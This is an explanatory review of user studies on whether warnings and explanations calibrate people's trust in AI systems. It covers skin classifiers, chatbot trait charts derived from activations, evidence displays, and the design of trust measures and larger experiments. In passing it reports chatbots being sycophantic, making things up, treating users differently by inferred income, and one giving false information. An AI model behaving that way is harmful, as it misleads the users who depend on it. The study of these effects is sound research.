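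The choice of benchmark also affects whether the disclosure counts as helpful. Ratings of 73 are closer than ratings of 67 to a benchmark of 80, but further from a benchmark of 60. Ventura and colleagues used six benchmarks, including accuracy and recall (the share of melanomas the classifier caught). For trust in individual predictions, the warned group and the group with no examples differed significantly in calibration on three of the six. The researchers had expected the disclosure to produce the best calibration and consider this partly confirmed. The evidence is weak because the same rise in ratings can count as better or worse calibration, depending on the benchmark.

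### Readings from inside a chatbot

If a display of a chatbot's internal state shows that it is inclined to make things up, the display is both an explanation of the chatbot's behaviour and a warning that it is unreliable. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026), which classifies interfaces built on readings of a model's internal state, lists only three examples for ordinary users. Sheer Karny, Anthony Baez and Pat Pataranutaporn of the MIT Media Lab built two. The third is TalkTuner, a dashboard by Chen and colleagues that shows what a chatbot has inferred about its user.

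For *Neural Transparency*, MIT researchers asked 80 people in the United States to design a chatbot for emotional support. Each person wrote a system prompt, a set of instructions for how the chatbot should behave, and then had ten minutes to chat with it and revise the prompt. Before chatting, 42 of them saw a circular chart that predicted how strongly their chatbot would show each of 16 traits. The traits came in opposite pairs, such as sycophantic and honest, or hallucinatory (prone to making things up) and truthful. Traits that could do harm were in a red part of the chart.

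The predictions came from the activations of a small language model, which are the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. For sycophancy, the researchers had the model answer questions under instructions to be sycophantic, and again under instructions to be the opposite. They averaged the activations over each set of answers and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a vector *b* that points in the direction of sycophancy. When a participant submitted a prompt, the program took the activations *a* at the end of the prompt and calculated

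*s* = (*a* · *b*) / ‖*b*‖

where ‖*b*‖ is the length of *b*. The score *s* measures how far *a* extends in the direction of *b*. With two numbers in place of thousands, *a* = (2, 1) and *b* = (3, 4) would give (6 + 4) / 5 = 2. A positive score appeared on the chart as "sycophantic" and a negative one as "honest", after the program had rescaled the scores so that people could compare traits.

To check the scores, the researchers had another language model write prompts meant to express each trait at five levels. The intended level explained between 73% and 90% of the variation in the scores for five of the eight pairs, including toxicity, but less than 60% for sycophancy. The hallucination score, which is the most like an unreliability warning, was the least dependable, with only 34% of its variation explained.

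After the chat, people who had seen the chart rated their trust in the chatbot at an average of 5.60 out of 7, compared with 5.13 for people who had not (p = .042, d = 0.46). The 2026 version of *Neural Transparency*, published in the proceedings of a conference on intelligent user interfaces, also concludes that the chart significantly increased trust.

The evidence for a rise in trust is weaker than this conclusion implies. Participants also rated their trust before anyone saw the chart, and the change from the first rating to the second did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .437). The group that would see the chart already tended to trust its chatbots more, though not significantly (p = .193). If the first ratings varied about as much as the second, that group started about 0.3 points ahead, more than half of the later gap of 0.47 points. The later gap was also the only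 significant difference among ten comparisons of the groups' questionnaire answers.

Even if the chart did raise trust, the warning may not have been the cause. One group saw a chart of a particular chatbot's traits, while the other saw a list of the same traits with general definitions. Both groups also answered a question about trust that mentioned that models can be sycophantic or honest, so everyone had some reason to think about the chatbot's faults. The chart must also have reassured some participants more than it alarmed them, since it could show that a chatbot was respectful and empathetic.

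Participants' predictions suggest that the chart did contain some bad news. Before seeing it, they estimated the traits that their prompts would produce, and on average they expected their chatbots to be more honest and truthful, and less sycophantic, than the scores indicated. Part of the mismatch may be an artefact of converting coarse ratings into the same units as the scores. But if the chart showed people that their chatbots were less honest than they had expected, and they still trusted them at least as much as the other group did, the bad-news argument is incomplete. The researchers suggest that people liked seeing evidence of how their prompts affected the chatbot, a reason for trust that has little to do with the honesty scores.

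The chart did not noticeably change what people did. Those who saw it wrote an average of 1.64 different prompts, against 1.58 for the others, and the final chatbots had similar traits. Yet participants who saw the chart rated it 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness. One participant did use it as a warning. They had asked for a truthful chatbot, saw that the chart gave honesty little weight, and then caught the chatbot giving false information. If many others had reacted this way, the group would probably have rewritten its prompts more often. The researchers point out that the task may have been too easy to reveal a benefit, since most sensible prompts produce an acceptable support chatbot.

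### A follow-up with the opposite pattern

The same researchers found a different pattern of trust in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, an experiment with 246 people and a larger model. All participants first chatted for ten minutes without a chart. In a second conversation, with a different chatbot persona, 81 again had no chart, 85 saw a chart based only on the system prompt, and 80 saw one that changed after every message. The changing chart also flagged the trait that had shifted most, so a user might read "Behavioral Swing: Sycophantic" below a message they had just sent. This experiment covered six pairs of traits and left out hallucination.

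Over the study, trust rose by 0.27 points on a 7-point scale among people who never had a chart (p = .014), but it did not rise among people who had one. If this difference is real, the charts kept trust from growing, whereas the chart in the earlier experiment was associated with higher trust.

However, the researchers do not report a direct comparison between the groups. Trust can rise significantly in one group and not in another even when the two changes are almost the same. For example, if trust had risen by 0.2 points in one of the chart groups, that rise might not have been significant, although it was only 0.07 points smaller than the rise in the group with the significant result.

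The tasks may also explain the difference. In the earlier experiment, people designed a chatbot themselves, and the chart could confirm that it had turned out as they wanted. One of them was "so proud of it". In the follow-up, people used chatbots that someone else had configured and were instructed to watch for changes in personality, so a fluctuating chart may have reassured them less.

The follow-up gives clearer evidence about calibration, which the researchers measured by asking people to rate the chatbot on each pair of traits after the conversation. They compared the ratings with the chatbot's scores, averaged over the conversation:

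error = √[(1/6) × Σ (rating − score)²]

The sum covers the six pairs, and a lower error means better calibration. People with either chart had a lower error than people without one (d = −0.36, p = .008), and the changing chart worked better than the fixed one (d = −0.32, p = .037). The benefit appeared mostly in conversations with a role-playing chatbot, whose behaviour varied more than an ordinary assistant's.

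Some improvement is unsurprising, because the charts showed participants the same kind of score that the researchers then used to mark participants' answers. The researchers reply that nobody could simply copy the answer, since participants had to judge the whole conversation and a chart shows only one moment at a time. That is a fair point about the changing chart, but the experiment still measures how well people's impressions match the model's internal scores, and those impressions may not be what a person needs to decide whether to believe an answer.

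One participant, P224, ignored the changing chart because they could read the replies for themselves, and gave the chatbot the highest possible rating for empathy. The researchers count this as a large error because the empathy score was negative after every message, but they also say the replies read as supportive on the surface. If a reply is supportive and useful, it isn't obvious that a person who calls it empathetic has misjudged it. The scores had closely followed the levels of empathy that the researchers asked for in test prompts, but this doesn't show that the scores match people's judgements of the replies.

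### When a display exposes bias

TalkTuner contains no message about whether an answer is right, but it can reveal a different fault. If a user changes the income that the chatbot has inferred, asks the same question again and gets a different recommendation, the user has evidence that the chatbot treats people differently and may wonder what it has been leaving out.

Chen and colleagues studied the dashboard with 19 people and found that exposing bias in this way often undermined trust. In their follow-up paper, the MIT researchers summarise other results of the study as improvements in perceived transparency and user experience. People can therefore like a display and trust the system behind it less, as with the driverless cars that admitted uncertainty. Because the study was small, it is better evidence that this can happen than of how often it does.

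The loss of trust also has a different cause than it would with a general warning. TalkTuner users see the fault occur in their own conversation, whereas people who read a disclaimer are only told that faults exist. The chart in *Neural Transparency* falls between the two because it predicts a fault that the user may not see.

### Evidence, contradictions and reasons against an answer

An interface can also warn people by showing how well the evidence supports an answer. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that lists the claims in a language model's answers about research papers alongside the evidence for them. The 26 participants used both this interface and an ordinary one during a writing task. They reported less trust in language models with PaperTrail (p = .015, d = 0.44), but neither their reliance (p = .313) nor their confidence (p = .525) changed significantly.

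This is almost the reverse of the finding about job applicants, where charts hardly affected reported trust but drew people closer to ratings that were too low. PaperTrail suggests that learning a new interface in limited time may have left people with little attention for editing their text. It also suggests that some users trusted the model more because they could check it, while others trusted it less because they saw its errors. Opposite changes in reliance could therefore have cancelled out, but this is a guess, and a sample of 26 is too small to rule out a moderate change.

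An explanation can reveal that an answer is wrong when its reasons contradict each other, as happened with the puzzle about Keira and Clarissa. A later study by Kim and colleagues, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), examined this in a large preregistered experiment. According to the summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but people over-relied less when the model cited sources or when a wrong explanation contained inconsistencies.

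An inconsistency within an explanation can warn readers about a particular case, even though nobody designed it as a warning. Readers can spot it from the explanation alone, whereas spotting the contradictions between the charts and the job applicants' CVs meant comparing the two. However, the finding about inconsistencies is an association, and explanations that contradict themselves may also be worse in other ways. Designers also cannot rely on inconsistencies as warnings, because a wrong answer can come with consistent reasons.

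A more dependable method is to have the model give reasons against its own answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) compared showing people a language model's solution to a problem alone, with the model's reasoning, with a summary of that reasoning, or with reasons for and against the solution. The study focused on false trust, which is the belief that a wrong answer is right. Participants also said whether they knew the answer to each problem at once, might solve it with more time, or could not solve it.

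People who thought they might be able to solve the problem benefited most from seeing the reasons for and against. With this display, they judged the answers most accurately and had the least false trust. People who already knew the answer didn't need an explanation to check the model's solution, and did very well with only the summary. People who could not solve the problem did better with any of the explanations than with the solution alone.

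This last result conflicts with the experiment on SAL3, the system that guessed. This may be because SAL3's explanations contained nothing that counted against its answers, whereas a list of weaknesses gives even inexperienced readers a reason to doubt a wrong answer. But a reasoning summary also helped these readers, so they may not have needed the criticism. To isolate the effect of the criticism, researchers would have to compare the full list with the same list minus the reasons against the answer.

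### Explanations attached to a warning

An experiment can also do the reverse, showing everyone a warning and only some people an explanation of it. *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021) describes one in which an AI system and a crowd of people together produced warning labels for news. One group saw the labels alone, and another saw them with an explanation.

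The explanation did not significantly change trust, which the researchers measured with questions about ability, benevolence and integrity (p = .33). People who paid more attention tended to trust the explained labels less, but this could easily be chance. The explanation also did not significantly affect how helpful or annoying people found the labels, or how well they thought they understood the process behind them.

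These labels warn readers about a news item, not about the AI's reliability, which is the kind of warning that matters for the skin classifier. Because the label is the AI's output, a reader who distrusts the AI may ignore it and share the false story. Lower trust in the AI could therefore do harm even if it doesn't make the reader trust the story more. Adding "This system can make mistakes" under the fake-news label would warn readers that the AI is unreliable, and it might weaken the warning about the story.

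### How the designs compare

The experiments differ in what the warning was about and in what the researchers kept constant:

| Experiment | Content of the warning | Kept constant | Measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ventura and colleagues** | Small changes to a photograph can change the output | Panel with heat map and reliability score | Trust in the system and in each prediction | No clear difference from one example of each kind without the warning |
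| ***Neural Transparency*** | Predicted traits, including sycophancy and hallucination | Trait definitions and a trust question that mentioned faults | Trust, changes to the chatbot | Higher trust afterwards, but no significantly greater rise; same behaviour |
| ***Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*** | Traits during a conversation, including sycophancy | Trait definitions and task | Trust, match with internal scores | Trust rose only without a chart; charts improved the match |
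| **Chen and colleagues** | Inferences about the user, which can expose bias | – | Trust, user experience | Exposed bias often undermined trust |
| ***PaperTrail*** | Evidence for each claim | Participants, who used both interfaces | Trust, reliance, confidence | Trust fell; no significant change in reliance |
| **Kim and colleagues (2025)** | Contradictions in wrong explanations | – | Reliance | Less over-reliance |
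| ***Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*** | Reasons against the answer | Type of problem | Accuracy, false trust | Best results among people with some familiarity |
| ***Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?*** | A news item may be false | Warning label | Trust | No significant difference with an explanation |

Trust fell when users could see a fault or a lack of evidence in the material in front of them, as with PaperTrail and TalkTuner. It may have risen when people learned more about the system in general, from example predictions or a chart of traits. This fits the idea that people judge a system by its performance when they see an error, and otherwise by how much it seems to disclose. But the pattern comes from a handful of studies with different tasks, and two of the studies in which trust fell had only 19 and 26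 participants.

Different studies measured trust and people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Neither *Neural Transparency* nor the study by Ventura and colleagues recorded whether people followed right or wrong outputs, so if trust rose in either study, that could have been good or bad. The two studies with the most encouraging results for detecting errors concern contradictions and counterarguments, which give the reader a reason to doubt a particular answer.

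Settling the question would require a much larger experiment than most of these. As a rule of thumb, a comparison of two groups needs about 16/*d*² people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations. For the difference of 0.46 in *Neural Transparency*, that is about 76 people per group, roughly twice as many as took part. If a warning changed trust by only 0.14 standard deviations, like the disclaimer about ChatAI in the German experiment, each group would need about 800 people.

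A study with those 1,600 people would show only whether a warning changes trust in a system that gives explanations. To learn whether the explanation alters the warning's effect, researchers would also need two groups without an explanation, one with the warning and one without. Detecting a difference of the same size between the warning's effects with and without an explanation would take about four times as many people in total, or roughly 6,500. That is a large study but a realistic one, since Warren and colleagues recruited 5,151 people for their online experiment on confidence indicators.

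## What trust measures capture and what they miss

Even a large experiment can't show whether a warning helps if its measure of trust doesn't detect the change the designer wanted. Most researchers measure trust by asking people about it. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI use questionnaires. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, of which 57 measured trust. Of these, 41 used people's own reports and 17 used behaviour, but only six used a measure of calibration, such as how often people trusted the AI when it was right.

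### Ratings and questionnaires

The shortest trust measures have one or two questions. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) describes a scale by Adams and colleagues on which people report whether they trust the machine and whether they are prepared to rely on it. Abbaspour Onari, Baer and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Trust in XAI*, used a single rating from −1 ("I distrust the model") through 0 ("I feel ignorant about the model") to 1 ("I trust the model"). People can answer such questions in seconds, so researchers can repeat them after every output. But one person may take "trust" to mean accuracy and another honesty, and a single answer doesn't show which.

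Longer scales reduce this problem by averaging the answers to many statements. Of these, researchers studying AI most often use the Trust between People and Automation scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. It has 12 statements, such as "I am confident in the system", and people answer from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven statements are positive and five are negative. To get a single score, researchers reverse the answers to the negative statements, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and average all 12.

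In the skin-lesion study, Ventura and colleagues gave participants the 30-item Trust in AI Scale before and after the 15 predictions, and the average score hardly changed (3.93 and 3.89 out of 5). The slider ratings collected after each prediction can show whether trust changes with the quality of individual outputs, which a questionnaire about the whole system cannot.

The Trust in AI Scale had high internal consistency in this study (ω = .92 and .93, where 1 is the maximum), meaning that people who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others. This doesn't prove that the scale measures trust, because 30 questions about how modern a screen looks could be just as consistent. Researchers therefore also check whether scores differ where trust should differ.

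Scharowski and colleagues tested the 12-item trust scale with 1,485 people in the United States. Each person watched one video of a chatbot and one of a driverless car, with one system working well and the other failing badly. The bad chatbot claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000, and the bad car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. Average trust was 4.57 for the good chatbot and 2.00 for the bad one, a difference of about two standard deviations. The scale can clearly distinguish a working system from a broken one, but a line of warning text has a much smaller effect, if any, and the study doesn't show that the scale can detect an effect that small.

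Researchers also often reword a scale to suit their study, which can change what it measures. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) applies a trust-in-automation scale to explanations, with statements such as "I mistrust the decisions of the explanation." An explanation doesn't make decisions, so some people may have answered about the AI instead. Trusting an explanation can also make people trust the AI less. If a heat map highlights an ink mark as a basis for the AI's melanoma score, a viewer may distrust the score because they trust the heat map.

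### Measures of behaviour

The simplest measure of reliance is the agreement rate, the share of a person's final decisions that match the AI's output. But people can agree with an AI without being influenced by it. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) therefore also uses the switch rate, the share of initial disagreements in which a person changes to the AI's answer.

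Suppose Ana and Ben each judge 15 cases. Ana's first answer matches the AI's in 12 cases, and she switches to the AI's answer in one of the other three, so her agreement rate is 13/15, or 87%. Ben's first answer matches in six cases, and he switches in three of the other nine, so his agreement rate is 9/15, or 60%. Both have a switch rate of one third, so Ana's agreement rate is higher only because more of her first answers matched the AI's.

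Weight of advice applies the same idea to numerical estimates. Ahn and colleagues used it to measure how far people moved towards the AI's speed-dating predictions. The measure is unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate. If someone first values a house at $300,000, sees the AI suggest $301,000 and settles on $305,000, the weight is 5.

Measuring the switch rate or weight of advice requires people to answer before they see the AI's output, and this step can itself change how they respond. Spillner and colleagues asked 298 people to predict whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out. The AI was right about 11 of the students. Some participants saw its prediction at once, and others had to give their own answer first. Those who answered first were more likely to follow the AI when it was wrong (the odds were about 1.6 times as high, p = .001), although an earlier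 study by Buçinca and colleagues had found less over-reliance with this procedure. The procedure also changed the effect of explanations on reported trust. Among people who answered first, those who saw explanations reported more trust than those who didn't (3.34 against 3.20 out of 5), but among people who saw the prediction at once, those who saw explanations reported less (3.09 against 3.25). An experiment that measures switching may therefore not predict what a warning does on the skin-lesion screen, which shows the score immediately.

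Researchers can avoid this problem by letting people choose between their own judgement and the AI's. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) had 236 people make this choice for a series of house prices. When they hid three of the ten facts about a house, every group chose the AI in more than half of the trials. People may have done so because they had less confidence in their own estimates, so even choosing the AI isn't a pure measure of trust.

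None of these measures shows whether following the AI was a good idea. To find that out, researchers have to measure over-reliance (the share of wrong outputs that people follow) and under-reliance (the share of right outputs that they reject) separately. In Bo and colleagues' logic questions, people who saw the disclaimer switched to right advice more often and to wrong advice less often. If right and wrong advice had been equally common in the cases where people and the AI disagreed, the overall switch rate would have fallen only from 61% to 57.5%, and the disclaimer would have seemed only to make people slightly less willing to change their answers.

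### How an average can hide a success

The same thing can happen to trust ratings. Suppose that people use two systems, one 90% accurate and the other 60% accurate, and rate their trust in each from 0 to 100:

| | Trust in the 90% system | Trust in the 60% system | Average trust | Average gap from accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the warning** | 70 | 70 | 70 | 15 |
| **After the warning** | 80 | 60 | 70 | 5 |

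Before the warning, trust is 20 points too low for the better system and 10 points too high for the worse one, an average gap of 15. Afterwards, the gaps shrink to 10 and 0, an average of 5. A researcher who compared only average trust would conclude that the warning had no effect, even though people had learned to tell the systems apart.

One objection is that trust ratings and accuracy have no common scale, so a rating of 70 doesn't mean that the person expects 70% of the outputs to be right. Suppose these people are cautious raters, and their ratings of 60, 70 and 80 mean that they expect 80%, 90% and 100% accuracy. The gaps are then 0 and 30 before the warning and 10 and 20 after it, an average of 15 in both cases, so the same ratings no longer show an improvement.

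This is a serious problem for any claim that a warning has brought trust closer to the correct level. It matters less for the claim that people now distinguish the systems better, because the difference between the two ratings grew from 0 to 20 under either interpretation. In Lee and See's terms, researchers need a common scale to measure calibration in the narrow sense, but not to measure resolution.

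Researchers can also ask a question whose answer is on the same scale as accuracy, such as how many of the next 100 outputs will be right. Ventura and colleagues asked participants to estimate the classifier's accuracy on the 15 predictions they had seen, and the best 10% could earn a bonus of £1.50. These answers can be checked against the truth, but they measure expected performance rather than willingness to depend on the system. Someone who expects 95% accuracy may accept a music recommendation but reasonably refuse to rely on a system with the same accuracy to diagnose melanoma.

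### Distrust and low trust

A person who has never used a chatbot may have little trust in it without distrusting it. Visser and colleagues describe a view from organisational psychology that trust is an expectation of benefit and distrust an expectation of harm, so one person can have both. Scharowski and colleagues give the example of someone who trusts a chatbot to write poems but always checks its scientific references. Many warnings are meant to produce this combination, in which people keep using the system but become more watchful.

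A single score can make such a success look like a failure. Suppose that a user gives every positive statement on the 12-item scale a 5 and every negative one a 2, which becomes a 6 when reversed. The total score is

(7 × 5 + 5 × 6) / 12 ≈ 5.4

After a warning, the user still gives the positive statements a 5 but raises the negative ones to 4. The score falls to about 4.6. A researcher would report a loss of trust, although the user is as confident as before and has only become warier.

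It is less certain that trust and distrust are two separate attitudes. Jian and colleagues treated them as opposites because people's scores on the two sets of statements had a correlation of about −.95. In the experiment with the videos, the correlation was only −.70. Scharowski and colleagues also compared a statistical model with one underlying attitude to a model with two, and the two-attitude model fitted the answers better, with an error measure of .103 compared with .157. That was still well above the .06 limit they had set as one of their criteria for a good fit.

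The two sets of statements may also have separated because of their wording. Some people misread negative statements, and others tend to agree with whatever they read. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that trust and distrust were related to different feelings. For example, trust correlated with positive feelings at .41, and distrust at only −.17. However, a tendency to give high answers to everything would produce the same pattern, since it strengthens positive correlations and weakens negative ones. Researchers can report the two scores separately without settling this question. Doing so takes no extra effort and would reveal a rise in wariness.

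Trust questionnaires can capture wariness only if they include negative statements. *PaperTrail*, a paper on an interface that lists the evidence for each claim, left out the statement "I am wary of the AI" because earlier work had found that the rest of the scale was more consistent without it. That is a sensible statistical reason, but the omitted statement measures wariness, which a warning is supposed to produce.

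### Questions that act as warnings

The wording of a questionnaire can also interfere with an experiment on warnings. One statement in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* is "The explanation works without mistakes." A similar statement, "The system works without mistakes", would be a poor way to test the effect of the warning "This system can make mistakes". Anyone who remembered the warning should disagree with the statement, which would lower their trust score however willing they were to depend on the system.

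Other statements could have the opposite effect and shrink the difference between the groups in an experiment. "I have to be careful regarding the use of the explanation" suggests that there is something to be careful about, so if both groups read it, the group without a warning receives a mild one. The trust question in *Neural Transparency*, which mentioned that models can be sycophantic, carries the same risk. So does the 12-item scale, which begins with its five negative statements.

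How much this matters in practice is unknown, but researchers could find out by giving half of the participants the questionnaire before the task as well as after it. If that half relied less on the AI during the task than the other half did, the questions had worked as a warning.

### When ratings and behaviour diverge

The experiment with the PaperTrail interface shows how difficult it is to interpret a change in trust without a change in reliance. The participants, who were scientists and engineers at NASA, edited two drafts of about 300 words that a language model had written about Mars exploration, one with PaperTrail and one with an ordinary interface that cited sources. Average trust in the language model was 3.68 out of 7 with PaperTrail and 4.22 without it. The researchers measured reliance by how much of the draft survived:

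reliance = 1 − (number of word edits / length of the longer text)

Reliance was the share of a draft's words that people kept, leaving out very common words. If someone replaced 50 words of a 200-word draft, reliance would be 0.75. Average reliance was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it, so the lower trust with PaperTrail did not lead to more editing.

Time pressure is one possible explanation. Participants had about 20 minutes per draft, and over half mentioned the lack of time. One wrote that the time limit had made them depend on the AI more than they otherwise would have. Participants may have distrusted the system and used its output anyway.

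But the measure of reliance may also have missed a change in behaviour. Someone who checks every claim, finds them all correct and leaves the text unchanged gets a score of 1, the same as someone who never read it. One participant made no edits but asked the model questions to verify its answers. Conversely, someone who rewrites a paragraph only for style appears to rely on the model less.

Some of the fall in trust may have come from irritation with PaperTrail's cluttered screen, even though the questionnaire was only about the language model. Participants rated PaperTrail less usable than the ordinary interface (4.48 compared with 5.05), and people who rated an interface less usable tended to report less trust in the model.

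With the ordinary interface, people who trusted the model more also edited less (a correlation of .57), but with PaperTrail this relationship almost vanished (.06). The researchers suggest the evidence display separated trust from reliance. But with 26 people, the 95% confidence intervals (about .23 to .78 and −.34 to .44) overlap, so the relationship may have changed much less than the drop from .57 to .06.

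Larger studies also find only a weak connection. Abbaspour Onari and colleagues asked 360 people to classify 20 mushrooms as edible or poisonous, or to hand the decision to an AI without seeing its answer. A right decision earned 15 points, and a wrong one cost 10 points for some participants and 25 for others. People kept 65% of the decisions for themselves and got about 45% of those wrong, while the AI was wrong in about 20% of the cases they gave it. With the higher penalty, a decision by the AI was therefore worth

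(0.8 × 15) − (0.2 × 25) = 7 points

on average, while a person's own decision lost about 3. After the task, people nevertheless reported more trust in the AI they had mostly declined to use.

Abbaspour Onari and colleagues conclude that "perceived trust" (the rating) and "demonstrated trust" (delegation, a form of reliance) are substantially different. They did not test this difference directly, and probably could not have, because a rating from −1 to 1 and a share of delegated decisions have no common scale. Someone who delegates 35% of decisions may still trust the AI a fair amount if they are also confident in their own judgement. The relationship between the two measures is better evidence. After accounting for the other factors, how much people had delegated explained only about 1% of the remaining variation in their later ratings (p = .035).

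In the experiment with university students, Spillner and colleagues found a correlation of .25 between reported trust and both the agreement rate and the switch rate, which corresponds to about 6% of the variation. They conclude that trust and reliance are distinct. That is plausible, but the true relationship is probably stronger than .25, because 15 yes-or-no decisions are a noisy measure of how much someone relies on an AI, and any such noise lowers the correlation. If every participant had had the same 73% chance of agreeing on each case, luck alone would have given their agreement rates a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, close to the actual 12.5. Luck probably played a smaller part than this comparison suggests, because some cases were easier than others.

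### What a measure of trust should include

Abbaspour Onari and colleagues quote a definition by Jacovi and colleagues in which a person trusts an AI to keep a "contract", meaning a particular thing it is supposed to do. The person must believe the AI is trustworthy for this purpose, perceive a risk, and accept being vulnerable to what the AI does. A good measure would therefore specify the task and give people something to lose.

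Many questionnaire studies fail this test. In Scharowski and colleagues' experiment, people who watched the good chatbot answer simple questions rated the risk at only 8 out of 100, so their trust scores may have been closer to an opinion about quality. The mushroom task is a better approximation because people could lose points, although the larger penalty did not significantly change how often they delegated.

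Röber and colleagues avoid trust scales altogether and record people's choices instead. They cite Miller (2022) and Jacovi and colleagues for the criticism that self-reports are unreliable, open to bias and easy to misinterpret. But Jacovi and colleagues' definition of trust includes a belief as well as an acceptance of risk, and choices alone don't reveal what people believe.

Scharowski and colleagues similarly argue for keeping self-reports, because trust is an attitude and a study that measures only behaviour doesn't measure it. Self-reports can reveal unease that doesn't show in behaviour. In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, people who knew little about universities reported less trust in the AI than others did but relied on it just as much. These users might be the first to give up the system if they had an alternative. Self-reports can also separate trust in the AI's ability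 from trust in its integrity, which the argument about honesty requires.

Strong and colleagues recommend combining ratings, behaviour and measures that compare reliance with the correct answer. They add that the healthcare studies they reviewed are too varied to show how much, or in which direction, stated trust differs from reliance.

### Why a null result is weak evidence

A warning may affect trust even when an experiment finds no significant difference, because the experiment may have too few participants to detect the effect. With about 75 people per group, an experiment has an 80% chance (its statistical power) of detecting a difference as large as the one in *Neural Transparency*. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations with the same power takes about 390 people per group.

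If the true difference is 0.2 standard deviations and an experiment has only 75 people per group, its power is about 23%, so more than three out of four such experiments would find no significant difference. The rest would overstate the difference, because it has to reach about 0.32 to be significant with groups of this size. A literature of small experiments can therefore consist of many null results and a few large effects, even if the warning has the same small effect every time. The experiment with PaperTrail was more efficient because each person used both interfaces, but with 26 people it still had 80% power only for changes of about 0.57 standard deviations of the individual changes.

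An equivalence test is a better way to show that a warning makes no important difference. The researcher decides beforehand on the smallest effect that would matter, for example 0.2 standard deviations in either direction. If the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −0.2 and 0.2, the result is evidence that any effect is too small to matter. (This corresponds to two one-sided tests at the usual 5% level, one against each limit.)

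Suppose two experiments both find a difference of 0.05. With 75 people per group, the interval runs from about −0.22 to 0.32, so the result is inconclusive. With 600 per group, it runs from about −0.05 to 0.15, which is evidence of practical equivalence. If the warning has no effect, the researcher needs about 430 people per group for an 80% chance of showing practical equivalence with a limit of 0.2.

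The choice of limit can decide whether a result passes the test. In the German experiment with ChatAI, trust was about 0.14 standard deviations lower with the disclaimer, with a 90% interval from about 0.28 lower to almost zero. This result would pass with a limit of 0.3 but fail with a limit of 0.2. Researchers therefore have to justify the limit before they see the data, for instance by asking how large a change in trust would lead people to follow noticeably fewer wrong outputs.

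Even a precise null result applies only to what the researcher measured. In the example with the two systems, average trust was 70 both before and after the warning, so an equivalence test on the average would show no change.

### An experiment that would answer the question

To find out whether warnings inside explanations improve trust, researchers would need to vary the warning, the explanation and the quality of the system independently. With two versions of each, this gives eight groups. For the skin classifier, half of the participants would use a system that is 90% accurate and half would use one that is 60% accurate. Half of the participants at each accuracy level would see a heat map. Each of these four groups would then be split again, with half reading a warning that the system is less reliable when there is ink on the skin and half reading a neutral sentence of the same length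 in the same place, so that the amount of text could not explain the result.

The photographs would need laboratory diagnoses so that the researchers know which outputs are right. Participants would earn money for correct decisions and lose some for wrong ones, which gives them a reason to care about errors. They would see the AI's output immediately, without first giving their own answer. A ninth group would judge the same photographs without AI to show how well people do alone.

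The researchers would record how often people followed right outputs and wrong outputs, separately for photographs with and without ink, and how many final decisions were correct. Only afterwards would participants fill in a trust questionnaire, with separate scores for trust and distrust, and estimate how many of the next 100 outputs would be right. These measures would distinguish results that an average trust score would confuse:

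| Effect of the warning on trust in the 90% system | Effect on trust in the 60% system | Effect on reliance | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rises** | Falls | More right and fewer wrong outputs followed | People distinguish the systems better |
| **Rises** | Rises | More outputs followed, right or wrong | The warning reassures people whatever the quality |
| **Falls** | Falls | Fewer outputs followed, right or wrong | The warning causes general suspicion |
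| **No change** | No change | Fewer wrong outputs followed, mainly on inked photographs | The warning works, but the ratings miss it |

Letting each participant use both systems would be more efficient, but for people who started with the bad one, that experience would also act as a warning.

With about 390 people in each of the eight groups (about 3,100 in total), the experiment would have 80% power to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the warning's effect on trust in the good system and its effect on trust in the bad one. That difference is averaged over people with and without a heat map. Detecting a change of 0.2 in the difference due to the heat map, with the same power, would take about 12,500 people. A team that could recruit only 3,100 might do better to show everyone the heat map and divide them into four groups of about 780. This would test whether a warning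 helps people who already have a heat map, but not what the heat map itself contributes.
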